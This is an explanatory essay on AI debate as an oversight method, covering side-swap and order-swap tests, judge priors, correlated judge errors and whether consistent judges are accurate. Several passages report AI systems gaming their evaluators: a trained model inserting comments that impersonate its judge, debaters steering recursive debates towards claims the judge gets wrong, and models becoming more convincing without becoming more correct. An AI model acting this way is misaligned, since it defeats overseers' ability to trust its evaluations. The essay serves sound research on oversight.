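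The copy that argues for what the model believes may also have an advantage. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the size of this advantage was not directly tied to a model's overall strength, so more capable models will not necessarily argue both sides equally well.

Even if the copies were equally able, one side might have more to prove. Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a more complex argument than the other. In their example, a claim is true only if several separate facts all hold, so its advocate must establish every one, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. If the case for the points system rests on five facts and there is time for three, its advocate cannot finish making it. An obfuscated argument is a more extreme case, because Bob loses even though Alice knows no more than he does.

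Self-play does not reliably correct a judge's false beliefs either. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic, then showed them debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell for two of the three judges, from 17 to 6 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 13 to 8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 4 to 20 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a judge told to hold a belief may cling to it more than one that holds it sincerely.

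### Observations that tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what happens next:

| Explanation of A's win from both sides | Next experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Rerun both arrangements with new speeches | Later flips favour A and B about equally often |
| The gap was unrealistically large | Repeat the swap with a gap typical of planned use | The same position wins with either advocate |
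| The positions are nearly equal | Have A and B debate questions with an obvious answer | The obvious answer wins whoever defends it |
| B missed an important argument | Give B a plain list of the points A made for the same position | The flip disappears |
| The judge responds to style | Have a third model rewrite all the speeches in one plain style | The flip disappears |

The side swap supplies the list for the fourth test, because A has argued for both positions. If B loses when defending the points system, the experimenter can give B the points A made for it and rerun the debate. She should also check which of those points are true, since B might win the rerun with a false one. In the fifth test, someone has to confirm that the rewritten speeches contain the same points as the originals.

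The experimenter can check whether A's advantage depends on rebuttal, without new speeches, by showing the judge only the opening speeches. If A still wins from both sides, its advantage doesn't depend on rebuttal. In the pairings where debate helped the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, verdicts based on the openings alone matched those based on the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time.

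She can also swap the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order greatly changes the result, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. If the order alone flipped the verdict, that would point to a problem with the format or the judge, even if A and B were equally strong.

The clearest evidence that a protocol tracks persuasion would come from a question with an obvious answer, debated with a realistic strength gap. The verdict would repeatedly flip when the stronger debater switched sides, but would stop flipping once someone rewrote the speeches in plain prose without changing their points.

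## What it means when the verdict survives the swap

A judge who never opened the transcript and recommended the points system every time would pass every swap test. Her flip rate and margin shift would be zero, and her flip threshold would be infinite, because no advocate for the points system would be weak enough to lose. A judge who tossed a coin once for each question and kept the result would do equally well, but she would be right only half the time on questions with an answer key.

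Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such a judge to a thermometer welded to one reading. They argue that a valid judge needs two properties, which they express as probabilities:

- S is the chance that the verdict stays the same after an edit that does not affect the correct verdict.
- R is the chance that the verdict changes after an edit that does affect it.

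The judge who always picks the points system has S = 1 and R = 0, while one who changed her verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Neither needs to understand the debate. Every combination in between is also possible, so a high S, which is close to what swap tests measure, implies nothing about R.

Chen and colleagues asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and tested how edits affected their verdicts. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The verdict stayed the same after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have changed it. The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than when it had been made more certain, for instance by removing a "may". A debate judge also has to notice when an advocate overstates a finding,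 though this study did not test debates.

Real judges can come close to giving one fixed answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes judges that gave the same label, such as "safe", so often that their raw agreement greatly overstated how well they agreed. Two judges who each say "safe" at random 95 percent of the time will agree on 90.5 percent of items.

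### Other causes of a stable verdict

The judge's prior is the simplest of these causes, and it probably explains much of the 84.5 percent agreement on moral scenarios. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, it picked the wrong claim in 92 percent of debates. With a true belief, it picked the correct claim in 93 percent of the same debates. So the two versions must have disagreed on at least 85 percent of the debates (93 + 92 − 100). Reading the debates moved them slightly further apart, yet each would probably look stable under a side swap.

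People's prior beliefs also affect how much they gain from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used disputed factual claims on subjects such as COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The judge's prior may be well founded, as it is on the easier moral scenarios. Even the unbiased judge that Kovařík and Carey describe starts with a prior that matches how the world is. But the government could then have gotten the same recommendation by asking the judge directly, without a debate.

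A position may also win whichever debater argues it because it is easier to defend, for instance when its advocate has fewer facts to establish. A debater who knows the right answer may still be unable to convince the judge of it. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic of mathematics solutions. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when its reward depended on convincing an AI judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly.

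Both debaters may also leave out the same thing. If the best argument for employer sponsorship is that it fills posts in remote hospitals, and neither model knows this, the argument will be missing from every run, whichever model defends the policy. Choosing debaters from different companies may help less than one would hope. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, varying the wording and presentation of each question in several ways. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, while independent failures would have produced only about 45 shared errors of any kind.

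Neither a side swap nor an order swap changes the framing of the motion, either. "Should the government replace employer sponsorship with a points system?" always makes the points system the proposal and employer sponsorship the status quo. Elasky and colleagues found that their judges tended to err by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. In 14 of the 20 combinations of judge, debater and format they reviewed, wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70 percent of the errors. If judges have a similar tendency to accept policy proposals, the proposed policy will have an advantage no matter who argues for it.

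An ambiguous motion can have a similar effect. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reviewed 12 debates about common misconceptions in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the debater assigned the wrong answer succeeded by interpreting the question in a way that supported it. Any competent debater assigned that answer could do the same.

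### Errors the judge makes every time

A judge's random mistakes cause flips, but systematic mistakes can make a verdict more stable. In the same review, 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems came from the judge's own reasoning errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. If a judge misreads a certain kind of argument every time, the position that relies on it will keep winning.

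People also make systematic errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources. A judge who never thinks about how a policy affects people still living abroad will ignore them whichever model defends the policy.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. In a recursive debate, the debaters narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller claims until the judge can decide one. A debater who can predict the judge's mistakes may be able to steer the debate towards a claim she will get wrong. Suppose she is wrong about 1 claim in 100, her errors are independent, and the debater can steer towards any of 50 claims. There is then about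 a 40 percent chance that she is wrong about at least one of them. If only advocates of the points system can reach such a claim, the points system may win no matter who defends it.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested juries of seven AI judges, some of which had been given false beliefs. Discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in juries that combined different models and personas. In juries made up of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent after discussion, though that drop could be due to chance.

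Even different models share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for correlated votes, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If all ten favour the points system before and after a side swap, the government should not count them as ten independent confirmations.

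### How much a pass should change one's mind

An invented example shows which explanations a pass can rule out. Call it a pass if the same position wins before and after the side swap. The experimenter considers three explanations of how the judge reaches its verdicts, and starts by thinking them equally likely:

| The verdict follows | Chance of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a flip |
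|---|---|---|---|
| The merits | 0.90 | 46% | 10% |
| The judge's prior | 0.95 | 49% | 5% |
| The debater's skill | 0.10 | 5% | 86% |

She finds the probabilities after a pass by dividing each explanation's chance of a pass by the sum of those chances, 1.95. For the merits, this gives 0.90 / 1.95, or 46 percent. The pass nearly rules out skill, but it does little to distinguish the merits from the prior, because a pass was almost equally likely under both.

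Repeating the test does little to show whether the verdict came from the merits or from the judge's prior opinion. After a second independent pass, the probability that debater skill explains the verdict falls below 1 percent, while the merits stand at 47 percent and the prior at 52. The prior gains slightly because a judge with a fixed opinion is even more likely to give the same verdict after a swap than one who weighs the arguments.

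The 46 percent for the merits is also too high, because the table leaves out other reasons a verdict might be stable. Suppose she adds a fourth explanation, that one position is easier to argue, and puts the chance of a pass under it at 0.90. If all four explanations start at 25 percent, a pass raises the probability of the merits only to 32 percent.

A flip would have been more informative, raising the probability that skill decided the verdict from 33 to 86 percent. Accounting for other possible causes of a flip, such as chance or nearly equal positions, would lower the second figure.

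### One gap, one judge and one moment

A pass at one strength gap, before one judge, says little about a much larger gap or a different judge.

If the winning position stays the same on all 50 questions in a test, it could still change on as many as 6 percent of similar questions, since 0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05. That limit would not apply to a debater looking for the judge's weak points, who would not choose questions or arguments at random. Carro and colleagues make this point about their own results, which concern average cases because their debaters argued fixed, assigned claims.

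Further training can change the result even if the judge stays the same. Kenton and colleagues never updated their AI judge during training. When the model being trained submitted mathematics solutions without an opponent, its reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable and the model's own accuracy eventually fell. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

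The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution, which is good evidence for debate. But when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, debate protected it less. Adding a rebuttal by the solver recovered most of the lost accuracy.

A swap test that a judge passed before training may therefore be weak evidence about the same judge afterwards. The developer should repeat the test during training, but even that will not catch every trick. If both debaters learn to impersonate the judge and the trick works equally well for either policy, swapping the debaters makes no important difference. If the trick works better for the points system, the verdict may even become more stable.

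Mathematics may also be an easy case. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when the question is subjective. Zhou (2026) reports a related problem in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where models trained against a judge without reference answers produced answers that were more convincing but not more correct.

### Checks that separate the causes

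The easiest addition is to ask the judge for its choice before it reads any debate. Suppose the points system wins 69 percent of debates between equal advocates, which is 0.8 in log-odds. If the judge chose it 69 percent of the time without a debate, the debates made no net difference. If the judge chose it only 30 percent of the time, or −0.85 in log-odds, the debates raised the log-odds by 1.65.

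This can help separate the merits from the judge's prior in the invented example. Suppose the judge initially leaned towards employer sponsorship, but the points system won whichever debater argued for it. The experimenter might expect this result 40 percent of the time if the verdict follows the merits, 5 percent if it follows the prior and 50 percent if it follows skill. Multiplying these by the probabilities after the pass raises the probability that the verdict follows the merits from 46 to 79 percent and lowers the probability that it follows the prior to 10 percent. If the judge had instead leaned towards the points system from the start, the probability for the merits would fall to 36 percent and the probability for the prior would rise to 61 percent.

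She can also choose judges with opposite initial views and see whether the same debates bring their views closer. If both groups end up favouring the points system, their initial views cannot fully explain the verdict. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the views of the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 moved apart instead.

To test the framing, she can reverse the motion and ask whether the government should replace a points system with employer sponsorship. She can also replace loaded names with neutral descriptions. Someone has to confirm that the new wording still describes the same two policies because, as Chen and colleagues point out, changing two words can alter the correct verdict even though rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

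The most direct test of whether the judge follows the argument is to remove the part that seems to have decided the debate. It might go like this:

1. Ask several readers which argument did most to win the debate for the points system. Suppose they choose its effect on wages.
2. Delete that argument, along with the opponent's replies to it, and show the rest to a fresh copy of the judge.
3. As a control, restore the wage argument and delete one of similar length that the readers thought unimportant.
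4. In another version, keep the wage argument but add a sound refutation of it to the opponent's speech.
5. Compare how often the points system wins in each version, using many repeats.

If the win rate of the side defending the points system falls from 85 to 55 percent without the wage argument but stays at 84 percent in the control, the judge was responding to that argument. If the win rate doesn't change in any version, the judge may be ignoring the arguments altogether, or the remaining arguments may be strong enough to justify the verdict. The experimenter can find out which by deleting the arguments one after another until even a supporter of the points system would agree that no case is left.

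She can also reverse a fact. For example, she might tell both debaters in one run that points systems raise wages, and in a second run that they lower wages. The judge should favour the points system less in the second run. *Beyond Accuracy* pairs its invariance tests with tests of this kind, in which the tester knows which way the output should move but not the correct output.

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues offers a design for comparing such changes with changes of style. They rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches alone. The rewrites used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. They then fitted

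log-odds of choosing side A = α + βx,

where x is 1 if side A's speeches had the new style, −1 if side B's did and 0 if neither did. Among 369 human judges, the new styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so an ordinary change of style would probably have less effect.

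An experimenter could apply the same formula twice to the immigration debate, once after adding jargon and once after removing the wage argument. If adding jargon moved the verdict by 9 points and removing the argument moved it by only 3, she should not trust the judge, even if the points system had won before and after every swap.

### Whether consistent judges are accurate judges

Research on AI judges outside debate has tested how well consistency predicts accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 models without an answer key. For each of 650 questions, the judges compared every pair among six answers, in both orders. The researchers counted how often a verdict changed with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. A judge who prefers answer 1 to answer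 2, answer 2 to answer 3 and answer 3 to answer 1 has made at least one mistake, even if we can't tell which verdict is wrong.

Less consistent judges made more errors on two benchmarks with answer keys. The rank correlations between inconsistency and error ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. This strongly supports using consistency to compare judges, at least across models that differ widely in ability.

The flip rate gives only a minimum error rate. If exactly one of the two positions is correct, each pair of opposite verdicts contains one error, so a flip rate of 30 percent means that at least 15 percent of the verdicts were wrong. A flip rate of zero gives a minimum of zero, which doesn't rule out any error rate.

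A high correlation across 13 judges also does not mean that the steadier of any two is better. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small models score each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores 97.3 percent of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3 percent, but Llama's scores agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Repeating a score on the same text is an easier test than comparing answers in both orders, which may be one reason this study's results differ from Feng's.

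The finance experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to a government assessing a single verdict, because it examined individual answers. Consistency was a useful sign of accuracy, since the models were wrong on 34 percent of the items where their answers varied but only 6 percent of those where they were highly consistent. However, the models were consistent on about 90 percent of all items, so 60 percent of the wrong answers were among the consistent ones. In more than three quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

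A developer who kept only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate by about a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percent. Requiring more consistency would not remove most of the remaining errors. The 5.8 percent also depends on the models' high accuracy on these questions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was also consistent, but it was wrong 92 percent of the time.

None of these experiments swapped the debaters' sides, so they do not show how accurate a verdict is when it survives a side swap. Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers by comparing the error rate of verdicts that survive the swap with that of verdicts that flip. The result might not carry over to moral and policy questions, where judges may have stronger priors and people disagree about what counts as an error.

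### Using the swap as a cheap screen

Swap tests are still worth running because they are cheap and good at finding one serious fault. Feng and colleagues estimate that their full check, with 19,500 judgments, takes under an hour and costs less than $7 using an inexpensive model. Human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000. Debates cost more because models have to write the speeches, and a frontier judge costs more per word. Even so, a side swap needs no answer key and no expert in immigration.

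Suppose a government has 1,000 policy questions, and the judge decides 300 on the merits, 500 on its prior and 200 on the debaters' skill. With the pass rates from the invented example, 765 verdicts survive the swap and 235 flip. Skill decided 180 of the 235, so experts who review the flipped verdicts first will spend most of their time on verdicts with a real problem. Skill decided only 20 of the surviving verdicts, but the prior decided 475. The government should therefore also ask the judge which way it leans on every question, which adds only a short prompt each time, and save the rewritten motions and deleted arguments for the most important decisions.

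The screen works less well once developers optimise for it. Feng and colleagues reduced their two measures of inconsistency by 16 and 11 percent by having the judge write criteria for each question and apply them to every comparison. Explicit criteria may well improve judgment, but criteria based only on economic growth would also make verdicts on immigration more consistent, while building a contested value into all of them. If developers chose judges by swap results alone, a judge that ignored the transcript would score highest.
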